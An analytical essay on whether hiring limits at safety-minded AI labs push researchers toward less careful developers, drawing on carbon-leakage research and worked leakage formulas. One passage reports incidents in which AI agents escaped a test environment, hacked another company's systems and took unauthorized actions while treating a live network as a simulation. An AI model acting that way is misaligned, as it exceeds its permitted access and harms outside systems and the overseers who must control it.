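# Hiring Restraint at Safety-Minded AI Labs and the Displacement of Researchers to Less Careful Developers

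## What hiring restraint is and who counts as a less careful developer

Hiring restraint is any limit on how many researchers an AI developer hires, where it hires them from, or what it pays them. A developer may adopt the limit itself, or a government may impose it. People who favor restraint on safety grounds hope to slow the growth of AI capability so that safety work has time to catch up. But a researcher whom a careful company turns away will probably get an offer from another employer, which may be less careful. Whether restraint lowers the total risk from AI therefore depends on where the researchers go and what they contribute there. Nobody appears to have measured this for restraint adopted on safety grounds, so the evidence has to come from how AI researchers already move between employers and from fields where employers or governments have limited hiring for other reasons.

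### Labs, open-weight developers and the people they compete for

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the clearest cases, and most lists add Meta and xAI. Training produces a file of numbers called the model's parameters, or "weights". Frontier labs mostly keep this file on their own servers and sell access to the model. An open-weight developer publishes the file, so anyone can run or alter the model, and nobody can take it back. Examples include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France. The two groups overlap, since OpenAI and Google have also published the weights of some of their smaller models.

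Both kinds of developer recruit from a small pool. A venture capitalist writing in Brookings' *Researchers United?* in early 2025 reported one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Standout researchers were then earning $5 million or more a year. Those numbers are old and the pool has grown, but supply probably still responds slowly to even very large offers, because research at a frontier lab may require doctoral-level training that takes years, whereas thousands of people could fill most jobs at an ordinary software company.

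As a result, researchers constantly move between companies. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, Google lost two prominent researchers in one month, Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. The startup Thinking Machines lost four of its co-founders within a year. Researchers who move cite money, but also access to computing power and a say in what the company builds.

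AI now does much of the research. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's AI agents produce more than three days' worth of research for each day its human researchers work. This could mean that headcount matters less than it used to, or that each researcher matters more because each now directs more machine work. Some researchers suspect that headcount will matter less, and want to sell their skills while those skills still command a premium.

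### The forms that restraint can take

The examples below are invented, to show what each form would look like in practice.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Hiring cap or freeze | A lab takes on at most 50 researchers a year, or none until it finishes a safety review |
| Pay cap | A lab offers no researcher more than $1 million a year |
| No-poach pact | Two labs agree not to recruit each other's staff |
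| Non-compete clause or waiting period | A contract bars a departing researcher from joining a rival for twelve months |
| Cap on capability roles only | A lab stops hiring people to make its models more powerful, and goes on hiring people to make them safe |
| Rule set by law | A government limits how many capability researchers any large developer may employ |

Most of these bind some developers and leave others free. The developers that a given restraint binds are "covered" and the rest are "uncovered". Displacement happens when a researcher works for an uncovered developer because of the restraint, and would otherwise have worked for a covered one. (The phrase "waiting period" also has another meaning in current debates about AI policy, where it refers to a delay before a lab may use a new model to help build its successors. That kind of waiting period restricts models and leaves people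 free to change jobs.)

The case for restraint starts from competition between labs, which Benton (2026) says in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Both are writing about the pace of AI in general, but their reasoning extends easily to hiring. Each researcher a lab wins makes that lab faster and gives its rivals a reason to bid for the next one, so labs that bid less should, other things equal, slow themselves and ease the competition somewhat.

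The leakage objection is that if a lab that cares about safety drops back from the frontier, labs that care less will set it. The blog essay *Two Anthropics* presents this view as the premise of Anthropic's whole strategy. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), gave an illustrative example. Suppose things have about an 80% chance of going well if your lab builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if anyone else in the race does. Stopping alone then looks worse than continuing. Hiring restraint adds a further risk, because the careful lab slows down and may also hand its rivals the people it declined to employ. How much this matters depends on the leakage rate, which is the number of extra researchers at less careful developers for each one that the covered labs forgo.

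Turning candidates away may have a second drawback, regardless of where they end up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over. Those companies, he says, then almost always take more interest in the practice. A lab that hires fewer people has fewer chances to apply that pressure. Amodei is an interested party, though, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates who want to look like a good cultural fit may name a practice that had little to do with their decision. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic's strategy induces other companies to race toward more powerful AI as well as toward better safety practices. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

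### How to judge carefulness

This assumes that someone can tell a careful developer from a less careful one. A less careful developer is one with weaker safety practices than the lab that restrains its hiring, so a company can be less careful than Anthropic and still be more careful than most.

The most systematic comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a voluntary company survey. Each expert decided how to weigh the indicators and gave letter grades by area, and the institute averaged the grades. The index uses the American grading scale, on which a C+ starts at 2.3 points and anything under 0.7 is an F.

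| Developer | Home | Overall grade (score) | Winter 2025 grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C (2.01) | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | F |
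| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | D | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | not graded | F | F |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and xAI's F is 0.05 short of a D-. The widest gap between neighbors, 0.69 points, is between Google DeepMind and Meta, which makes it the natural place for a line between more and less careful developers. A researcher who ends up at OpenAI instead of Anthropic joins a company that scored 0.38 points lower, while at xAI the difference is about 2 points. The scores measure conduct, so a company with half the score does not necessarily create twice the risk. The whole field did badly on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very powerful AI, and the best grade there was a D+.

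A second kind of evidence comes from published safety frameworks, in which developers name the dangerous capabilities they will test for and the safeguards they will apply if they find them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have one. The reviewers urged Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a full framework. But a framework is only a promise, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came near certain red lines. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that this voluntary system is weakening before governments have put anything durable in its place.

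Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies at the top of the table, are the strongest reason to doubt the ranking. The index's evidence stops at June 3, 2026, before these incidents were reported. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported two incidents of its own in late July. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes one in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, and kept treating its surroundings as a simulation even after encountering evidence that it was on the live internet.

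Anthropic's defenders can say that its incidents were less severe, but Benton, who worked on safety there until late August, thinks this is partly luck. The company also did not foresee its own pause. When OpenAI announced that it had paused some training, Anthropic's position was that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might call for a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too (Mills and Sabin, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

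Counting disclosed incidents would be a bad way to rank developers, though, because a company has to monitor its agents to notice that one has escaped, and then has to decide to tell people. A developer that does neither will have a clean record. The incidents are good evidence that the top-graded labs are not safe in any absolute sense, but they are much weaker evidence that xAI, where the reviewers saw no sign of a meaningful safety team, is as careful as those labs.

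Some critics dispute what the index measures. Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, emphasizes that the top-ranked company, Anthropic, is also the one reportedly linked to the missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed around 120 people. Anthropic came first even though the reviewers criticized its "questionable military engagements". Someone who cares mainly about military use might rank the nine companies quite differently from someone who cares mainly about losing control of AI systems.

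Foreign developers are not necessarily less careful than American ones. The three failing companies come from three continents, and xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. On current harms, which covers damage from today's models, those two Chinese companies each got a C- and Meta got a D-. The reviewers added that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect the rules they operate under rather than their own initiative. Mistral came last despite the EU's relatively strict AI law.

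It is harder to judge whether developers who release open weights count as less careful. Publishing the weights removes a layer of protection, because users can strip out safeguards and the developer can't withdraw the model. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) also reports that open-weight models fared worst in a tracker of how AI models behave as agents. But that result is an average over a group, and a small open model from a lab that tested it thoroughly may well be less dangerous than a far more capable closed model from a lab that did not.

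### Does any lab limit hiring for safety reasons?

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that any AI lab has capped its hiring, pay or recruiting from rivals to reduce risk. A lab could slow its recruitment without announcing it, though, so the lack of public evidence doesn't show that none has.

The restraint labs have shown is in training. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, and that OpenAI has taken a similar step. The gain may be small. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic's delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime.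 More than 1,100 employees of leading labs have also signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the US government to help build a way of slowing development.

Redeployment is the closest thing to a limit on capability roles. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers onto security work starting in April, Nolan reports, and it now plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team. This changes what people work on without sending them to a competitor, unless some dislike the new job enough to leave. Amodei has also reportedly worried that recent recruits are joining for the money rather than the mission. A lab that acted on that worry would reject some strong candidates, but it would employ just as many researchers if it filled the same posts with other people.

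Companies also freeze hiring for commercial reasons, such as a shortage of money, a reorganization, or AI agents taking over part of the work. The motive makes no difference to a researcher who doesn't get the job, but it matters to anyone using these freezes as evidence about the effects of safety-motivated ones. A downturn tends to hit many employers at once, so people turned away by one company find few openings elsewhere. If a single lab stops hiring for safety reasons while its rivals are all recruiting, the people it turns away have plenty of other offers, and more of them will probably join a competitor.

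## How carbon leakage works and how far the comparison with AI researchers holds

Climate economists have worked on a version of this problem for decades. When one country makes it expensive to emit carbon dioxide, some of the emissions it prevents turn up in countries with weaker rules. This is carbon leakage, and economists usually express it as a ratio:

leakage rate = increase in emissions outside the covered area ÷ reduction in emissions inside it

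Suppose a country starts taxing carbon and its factories emit 100 tons less as a result. Some of their customers switch to foreign steel and cement, and factories abroad emit 25 tons more. The leakage rate is 25%, and world emissions fall by 75 tons. At 100% the tax leaves world emissions unchanged, and above 100% it raises them. The rate can also be negative, if emissions fall abroad as well as at home. Both changes are relative to what emissions would have been without the tax, which nobody can observe, so every estimate depends on a model or a comparison group.

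The leakage rate for researchers has the same form, with people in place of tons.

### The channels, and what they would look like in hiring

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies of schemes in which a government caps total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. It sorts leakage into five channels: competitiveness, energy prices, technology, income, and leakage within the regulated economy. Nobody seems to have tested any of these channels on AI hiring, so the counterparts suggested here are inferences.

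Competitiveness is the most familiar channel. A carbon price raises costs for the companies that pay it, and they may lose sales to foreign competitors or build their next plant somewhere else. Chen and colleagues found little sign of lost sales. The pooled effect from three studies of international trade was statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, four studies together showed a clear shift in investment toward places without a carbon price. In China's regional pilot schemes, the shift was visible within about three years, even though the average price was only about $5 a ton. Some studies found a larger shift in industries that can relocate easily or that have little capital tied up in buildings and equipment.

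In hiring, the counterpart is a researcher who takes a job at a developer not covered by the restraint. Hiring restraint should leak faster than a carbon price does, because a researcher in San Francisco can often change employers without moving, while relocating a steel mill takes years. Restraint can also leak indirectly. If the restrained lab's models fall behind, customers and investors may take their money to its rivals, which can then hire more people, whether or not the lab had turned any of them away.

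Carbon leakage probably happens more through fuel prices than through lost competitiveness. When covered countries buy less coal, oil and gas, the world price drops and everyone else burns more. Böhringer and Rosendahl (2026), in *Understanding Carbon Leakage*, simulated EU climate policy and found that this effect outweighs lost competitiveness unless fuel supply responds strongly to price and fuel demand responds weakly. Supply matters because if producers extract less when the price drops, some of the fuel that covered countries gave up stays in the ground. If producers extract the same amount at any price, other countries burn all of it.

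Pay plays the same role in hiring. When the leading labs bid less for researchers, pay falls and uncovered developers can afford more of them. If covered labs employ 100 fewer people, and all 100 would accept lower pay rather than leave the field, pay drops until other employers have hired them all. If 40 would rather do something else, other employers hire 60, and the leakage rate is lower still if some of those 60 join labs that are just as careful. The supply of experienced researchers responds slowly to pay, so in the short run the number hired elsewhere is probably closer to 100 than to 60. Over a longer period, lower pay should steer some students into other careers and reduce this kind of leakage. Leakage also depends on other employers' demand for researchers. A developer that is short of computing power may have little use for more of them, even at lower pay.

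The technology channel can work in the opposite direction. A carbon price gives companies a reason to invent cleaner processes, and if foreign companies copy them, emissions fall abroad too. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021) cites a study which found that the EU's emissions trading system significantly increased low-carbon innovation at regulated firms. The review by Chen and colleagues contains no after-the-fact evidence on whether such inventions cut emissions abroad.

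In hiring, the technology channel could reduce risk if safety methods spread from careful labs to careless ones. But hiring fewer people produces safety methods only if the lab spends the time it gains on safety work. A hiring cap gives a lab a much more direct reason to get more capability out of each researcher, such as by handing more of the research to AI agents. If other labs copied those techniques, the technology channel would add to the risk.

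The income channel has no close counterpart in AI hiring. A carbon price makes the covered country slightly poorer, so it buys less of everything, including imports, and modelers disagree about whether the net effect is to raise or lower foreign emissions. A lab that employs fewer researchers saves money, at least at first, and a few hundred research jobs are too few to change what a country can afford.

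Internal leakage happens when a rule covers only part of an economy. Chen and colleagues cite models in which exemptions for small emitters push production toward unregulated firms that pollute more. A law that limited hiring only at the largest AI developers could have the same effect. Chen and colleagues also cite a simulation of a scheme that covers power plants in several northeastern US states. In the simulation, higher electricity prices lead some firms and households to burn fuel directly instead.

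A lab has even easier substitutions. Under a cap on capability roles, it could call the same people infrastructure engineers or safety researchers, bring in contractors, or put the new posts in an affiliate that the cap doesn't cover. Capability work would then continue at about the same level without anyone joining a competitor, so a count of departures wouldn't show the substitution.

Competition for labor or equipment can even make leakage negative. Misch and Wingender describe a model in which companies that pay a carbon price use less energy and more of some other input, which raises the price of that input and leads companies outside the scheme to produce less. Something similar might happen if a lab stopped hiring capability researchers and spent the savings on recruiting people from its rivals' capability teams to do safety research.

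### How much carbon leaks

Estimates of leakage come either from simulations of a policy or from statistical analysis of what happened after carbon or energy prices changed. Among the 25 simulation studies whose results Chen and colleagues could compare, leakage ranged from about −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. They call the mean illustrative and warn against applying it to other schemes. The earlier benchmark, *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014), collected 310 estimates, also from 25 studies. The estimates for policies with no charge on carbon-intensive imports averaged 14%, and most fell between 5% and 25%.

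It isn't obvious which average to prefer. In Branger and Quirion's 2013 working paper, an earlier version of the article, models of the whole economy gave leakage rates about 6 percentage points higher than models of particular industries. Chen and colleagues found that whole-economy models gave rates about 17 points lower than other models. Since two careful reviews disagree about the direction of this effect, their averages probably depend a good deal on which studies each included.

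Carbon prices have historically been low and have varied little, so in one of the after-the-fact studies, Misch and Wingender used energy prices instead, which taxes raise by very different amounts in different places. They estimated how domestic emissions and the carbon embodied in traded goods responded. Their figures imply that a 1% rise in US energy prices cuts domestic emissions by about 14.5 million tons. The carbon in American exports falls by about 0.8 million tons, and the carbon in imports rises by about 0.2 million. Factories abroad therefore emit roughly 1 million tons more, which is 7% of the domestic cut.

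The same calculation gives 44% for Luxembourg, because it trades so much. The carbon in its exports equals about 65% of its domestic emissions, compared with 9% for the US. The market for AI researchers is probably more like Luxembourg than the US, since most people a frontier lab wants to hire could get an offer from a competitor.

Two papers from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also estimate leakage through trade. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) examines how the strictness of climate policy affected manufacturing imports. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk* uses data on individual cement and steel plants and describes its leakage figure as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

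| Source | Evidence | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 25 simulation studies | Mean 27%, range −8% to 90% |
| Branger and Quirion | 25 simulation studies, policies with no charge on imports | Mean 14%, mostly 5% to 25% |
| Misch and Wingender | Energy prices in 38 countries and 21 sectors, 2005–2015 | Mean 25% |
| Hemmerlé and colleagues | Climate policies in 49 countries and 14 manufacturing sectors, 2000–2020 | Median about 3%, mean 14% |
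| *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk* | Cement and steel plants, 140 countries | About 13% |

Mean leakage in Hemmerlé and colleagues is higher than the median because most combinations of country and sector leak very little, while a few, such as basic metals and industries in small open economies, leak a lot. Hiring could easily follow the same pattern, with most displaced researchers making little difference and a few making a large one.

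### Why simulations and observations disagree

Until recently, most after-the-fact studies found almost no leakage, even though simulations predicted it. This is partly because the policies were mild. Permits in the EU's trading system were cheap for years, and vulnerable industries got many of them free. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the system led multinationals to move emissions out of Europe between 2007 and 2014. Chen and colleagues report that the study found no significant evidence of this.

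Low carbon prices can't be the full explanation, though. Prices were also low in China's pilot schemes, yet regulated companies there shifted emissions to unregulated sister firms. In Tokyo and neighboring Saitama, by contrast, companies cut emissions at both their regulated and unregulated sites.

The methods also differ in what they can detect. An after-the-fact study typically compares companies that face a carbon price with companies that don't. If the policy lowers fuel prices worldwide, both groups benefit and the comparison misses the effect. Simulations can include the fuel price, but they depend on assumptions about how strongly people respond to prices. Many also assume that capital can't move, which rules out the investment leakage that researchers have since observed. *Empirical evidence and projections of carbon leakage* (Caron, 2022), a chapter that reviews both kinds of study,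 is subtitled "some, but not too much, probably", which still seems about right.

Measuring leakage from hiring restraint involves the same difficulties. If a lab sets a cap above the number of people it wanted to hire anyway, the cap displaces nobody, and we couldn't infer from the absence of leakage what a strict cap would do. Tracking the people a lab turned away would not be enough either. If xAI hires one of them in place of another candidate, its research staff is no larger than it would have been. If lower pay lets xAI recruit ten more people who never applied to the restrained lab, those ten are leakage, but a study of rejected applicants would miss them. A study would need to estimate the change in total research staff at less careful developers, compared with what they would have had without the restraint.

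### Where the comparison breaks down

A leakage rate means something different for researchers than for carbon, because a researcher's effect on risk depends heavily on the employer, while a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Economists measure carbon leakage in emissions, so the rate already reflects how dirty the foreign factories are. If a country makes 100 tons less steel and foreign mills that emit twice as much carbon per ton make 25 tons more, the leakage rate is 25% for steel but 50% for carbon.

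Carbon leakage is measured in emissions, so a rate of 50% always means that half the policy's benefit remains. Counting displaced researchers is more like counting tonnes of relocated steel production. A 50% rate could leave most of the benefit or eliminate it, depending on how much the researchers contribute in their new jobs and how much riskier the work is there.

Leakage rates above 100% are rare in the climate literature. Branger and Quirion note that they are possible in theory if producing goods abroad emits more carbon, but none of the estimates they reviewed came close. One study that Chen and colleagues discuss puts leakage from power generation at 42% and argues that the total could exceed 100% once it includes extra American coal exports and extra gas production worldwide. The possibility that restraint backfires deserves more attention in AI hiring than it gets in climate policy,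 because safety practices could differ greatly between AI developers.

Other differences suggest that leakage may be less of a problem in hiring than in carbon policy. A buyer of steel mostly wants a good price, but researchers care whom they work for. Someone who applied to Anthropic because of its safety work might turn down xAI at almost any salary and go to a university or a government institute. Others mainly want money or computing power and would go to a competitor. A lab can therefore influence its leakage rate somewhat by choosing whom to turn away, although it would have to guess what each candidate would do next.

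Researchers who leave a frontier lab also take knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed, and may save a new employer from repeating those failures. Applicants the lab never hired know much less, so a hiring freeze should do less harm in this respect than a pay cut that drives out existing staff.

AI labs are also racing each other, which has no close parallel in heavy industry. A steelmaker in India doesn't raise its output for fear that a European rival is about to make a decisive breakthrough, but AI developers do worry about this. If a leading lab visibly slowed down, some of the others might therefore feel able to slow down too, and leakage would be lower than the climate figures suggest. They might equally see a chance to take the lead and hire faster. Evidence from heavy industry can't tell us much about which response is more likely.

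### What carries over to hiring

Because of these differences, there's no good reason to expect talent leakage of 14% or 27%. But some of the climate findings rest on more general reasoning. The most useful is that leakage tends to shrink as coverage grows, because the activity has fewer places to move to. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, covering another 10 percentage points of world emissions lowers the leakage rate by about 4.7 points.

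The size of that effect is much less certain than its direction. Branger and Quirion estimated that expanding from Europe alone (15% of world emissions) to a coalition of most industrialized countries plus China (71%) would lower leakage by only about 7 percentage points. The newer figure would imply a drop of about 26 points.

Leakage also depends on who joins. In one simulation in the newer review, leakage through competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's efforts, because China is a huge market and makes so many energy-intensive goods. An equivalent agreement for AI would cover the developers most likely to hire the people the restrained labs turn away. These may not be the developers with the largest staffs. A pact between Anthropic and Google DeepMind that left out OpenAI and Meta would probably have high leakage.

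A single lab acting alone may resemble a US state more than a country. In another simulation from the same review, California's carbon market has a leakage rate of 45%, mainly because the state can buy electricity from its neighbors. But companies in Tokyo and Saitama, which are also small jurisdictions, cut emissions outside the covered area as well, so small schemes risk leakage but do not always cause it.

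Chen and colleagues found that a higher carbon price barely changes the leakage rate. A higher price should still cut more emissions at home, so the same rate means that more tons move abroad. If hiring worked the same way, a strict cap would displace more people than a lenient one, but not a larger share of those turned away. Hiring may well not work this way, because a lenient cap probably affects weaker candidates first, and they may have fewer offers from other labs.

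Governments have two main tools against carbon leakage. The first is free allowances, which give companies in vulnerable industries some or all of their permits without charge and so reduce their incentive to leave (Zaklan and Bauer, 2015, *Europe's Mechanism for Countering the Risk of Carbon Leakage*). The closest equivalent in hiring would be to pay researchers to stay. The second tool is a border adjustment, which charges importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods. Between 2026 and 2034, the EU is phasing in a border adjustment and phasing out free allowances for the industries the adjustment covers, according to the consultancy Frontier Economics.

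In simulations, anti-leakage measures reduce leakage but don't eliminate it. Chen and colleagues find that these measures lower the leakage rate by about 9 percentage points. The estimates collected by Branger and Quirion average 6% with border adjustments and 14% without them.

A border adjustment for AI would be a charge on the products of developers not covered by the restraint, or a ban on selling them. Only a government could impose either one, and it would struggle to collect a charge on an open-weight model that anyone can download for free. Climate border adjustments also have gaps. *Export Carbon Leakage*, from Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, points out that the EU's scheme does nothing for European exporters who compete in countries with weaker climate policies. Nor do border charges prevent leakage through lower fuel prices, and the equivalent in hiring would be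 leakage through lower pay. A charge on a careless developer's products would reduce its revenue, but the restraint would still have made researchers cheaper for it to hire.

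## Calculating whether displacement cancels the benefit

When careful labs hire fewer researchers, researchers become cheaper for other employers. How many of them are then hired by less careful developers depends on the market for researchers, and a basic supply-and-demand model gives a formula for this leakage rate. Calculating the change in risk from that rate requires two more numbers. The values in the worked cases below are illustrative, because nobody has measured most of them for AI labs.

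### The leakage rate in a simple labor market

Suppose 1,000 people do AI research, all at the same market wage. Covered labs employ 600 of them and uncovered developers employ the other 400. The covered labs then cut a few research jobs. Pay falls, uncovered developers hire more people, and some researchers leave the field or never enter it.

Three quantities decide how many people go each way:

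- **s** is the uncovered share, meaning the fraction of all researchers who work for uncovered developers. Here it is 0.4.
- **ε** (epsilon) is the elasticity of uncovered demand, or the percentage by which uncovered developers expand their research staff when pay falls by 1%.
- **η** (eta) is the elasticity of supply to the field, or the percentage by which the total number of researchers shrinks when pay falls by 1%.

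Suppose ε = 1 and η = 0.5, and the covered labs cut enough jobs to lower pay by 1%. Uncovered developers then add 1% to their staff of 400, which is 4 people, while the field loses 0.5% of its 1,000 members, which is 5 people. The covered labs must therefore have cut 9 jobs, 4 of which reappeared at uncovered developers, so the leakage rate λ is 4/9, or about 0.44.

The general formula follows in the same way. When pay falls by 1%, uncovered developers gain εs percent of the whole field and the field loses η percent. The cut at covered labs is the sum of the two, so

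λ = εs ÷ (η + εs)

The table applies this to three cases, all with ε = 1 and a field of 1,000 people. The middle columns give the number of people involved when pay falls by 1%.

| Case | s | η | Jobs cut at covered labs | Extra hires at uncovered developers | People leaving the field | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint covers 60% of researchers | 0.4 | 0.5 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 0.44 |
| Restraint covers 90% of researchers | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0.17 |
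| Nobody leaves the field | 0.4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Wider coverage lowers leakage, as it does for carbon, but only if some people are willing to leave. When η is zero, λ is 1 no matter how small the uncovered share is.

Economists already use a formula of this form for forests. Murray, McCarl and Lee (2004), in *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs*, studied what happens when a government protects one forest and loggers cut down another instead. Protection restricts supply rather than demand, and so raises the price of timber, but the algebra is the same. With both elasticities equal to 1 and a protected forest that had supplied a tenth as much timber as the unprotected ones, they calculate that 47% of the carbon saved is lost to logging elsewhere. They also show that smaller restrictions leak proportionally more, so even a small project can't ignore leakage. Their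 estimates for actual US forestry programs range from under 10% to over 90%, depending on the activity and the region. That range, in a market with good data on prices and quantities, is a reason not to expect a precise figure for AI research.

One of the model's two clearly false assumptions is that there is a single market wage. Labs bargain separately with senior researchers, and a hiring freeze at Anthropic may barely change what Meta offers someone it was already pursuing.

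The other assumption, that every uncovered developer is less careful, matters most when a lab acts alone. Suppose the restrained lab employs 100 of the 1,000 researchers, other careful labs employ 500, and less careful developers employ 400. With the same elasticities, a 1% fall in pay now corresponds to 14 jobs cut. Nine of those people end up at other developers, 5 at careful labs and 4 at less careful ones. The share who stay in the field is higher than in the first case (64% against 44%), but the leakage rate to less careful developers is lower, at 29%. The lower rate isn't purely a gain, because capability work at the other careful labs adds risk too. Adding a less careful developer to a pact reduces leakage as defined here, but adding more careful labs doesn't necessarily do so.

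### From leakage to risk

Let the risk that one more capability researcher would have added at a covered lab equal 1. If the lab forgoes the hire, that unit disappears. In its place, λ researchers turn up at less careful developers. Each contributes q times as much to AI capability as they would have at the covered lab, and each unit of capability work there is k times as risky. The net change in risk per hire forgone is

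−1 + λqk

A negative result means that restraint lowers risk, which happens only when the leakage rate λ is below the break-even rate, 1 ÷ (q × k). If a displaced researcher is half as productive in the new job (q = 0.5) and work there is four times as risky (k = 4), the break-even rate is 0.5.

| Case | λ | Change in total capability work | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint covers 60% of researchers | 0.44 | −0.78 | −0.11 |
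| Restraint covers 90% of researchers | 0.17 | −0.92 | −0.67 |
| Nobody leaves the field | 1 | −0.50 | +1 |

In the first case, displacement cancels almost nine tenths of the benefit. In the third, restraint adds twice as much risk elsewhere as it removes, so total risk rises by one unit. Total capability work still falls by half a researcher in that case, so restraint can slow the field while making it more dangerous.

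A lot of the disagreement about restraint comes from different estimates of k. If you think all the frontier developers are about equally dangerous and the main problem is the speed of progress, then k is close to 1. As long as people lose some productivity by moving, q × k is then below 1, the break-even rate is above 100%, and restraint can't backfire in this model at any leakage rate. If you think it matters a lot who builds the most powerful systems, k is large and even a little leakage can make restraint backfire. At q = 0.5 and k = 20, for example, the break-even rate is 10%.

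The calculation so far assumes that the person turned away would have done capability work. Hiring a safety researcher lowers risk, so forgoing the hire raises it. If we assume for convenience that one safety researcher removes as much risk as one capability researcher adds, the first term changes from −1 to +1. If the person then does capability work at a less careful developer, the total is 1 + λqk, or about +1.89 in the first case. If the person does safety work there instead, the second term also changes sign, and the three results become +0.11, +0.67 and −1.

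The −1 depends on safety work being four times as valuable at careless companies. A company that ignores its safety staff will get much less out of them than that, so the −1 is a weak argument for sending safety researchers to such companies.

A general hiring freeze turns away both capability and safety researchers. If everyone displaced does capability work in their new job, including those who would have done safety work at the covered lab, restraint raises total risk in the first case when more than about 6% of the people turned away would have done safety work. In the second case, the threshold is about a third. A freeze that doesn't exempt safety roles is therefore worthwhile only if leakage is very low.

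### Measured inputs and guesses

Of the five inputs, only η has anything close to a direct measurement, and that measurement doesn't come from AI labs. Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, used US patent applications from 1970 to 2019 to see how inventors respond when a research field becomes more lucrative. They estimated the payoff from how a company's share price moved when it won a patent. When the payoff in a field rose by 1%, the number of inventors working in it rose by 0.14%. For 1996 to 2019, the increase was 0.07%. Over ten-year periods, which give people time to retrain, it was about 0.12% to 0.3%.

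These are all well below the 0.5 in the worked cases, and the difference matters a lot. With restraint covering 60% of researchers and the other values unchanged:

| η | Where the value comes from | λ | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | Inventors, 1996–2019, year to year | 0.85 | +0.70 |
| 0.14 | Inventors, 1970–2019, year to year | 0.74 | +0.48 |
| 0.3 | Inventors, top of the ten-year range | 0.57 | +0.14 |
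| 0.5 | Illustrative value used above | 0.44 | −0.11 |
| 0.74 | Undergraduates choosing an occupation | 0.35 | −0.30 |

The last value is from a survey that Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues cite for comparison. It suggests that people who haven't specialized yet respond to pay far more than working researchers do. A lab could count on some of that response if its hiring restraint lasted a decade, but probably not if the restraint were meant to gain a year or two before AI reaches some critical level.

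The patent figures may not carry over to AI researchers. Patent value is only a rough proxy for what an inventor earns, and the estimates differ greatly between fields. For electronic circuitry the elasticity was 2.27, which would lower λ to 0.15. On the other hand, leading AI researchers earn so much more than they could elsewhere that a modest fall in pay seems unlikely to drive many of them out. Older work also points to a low η. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee 1998) found that government research spending raises scientists' pay significantly, because their supply is quite inelastic and a good part of the money goes into higher salaries.

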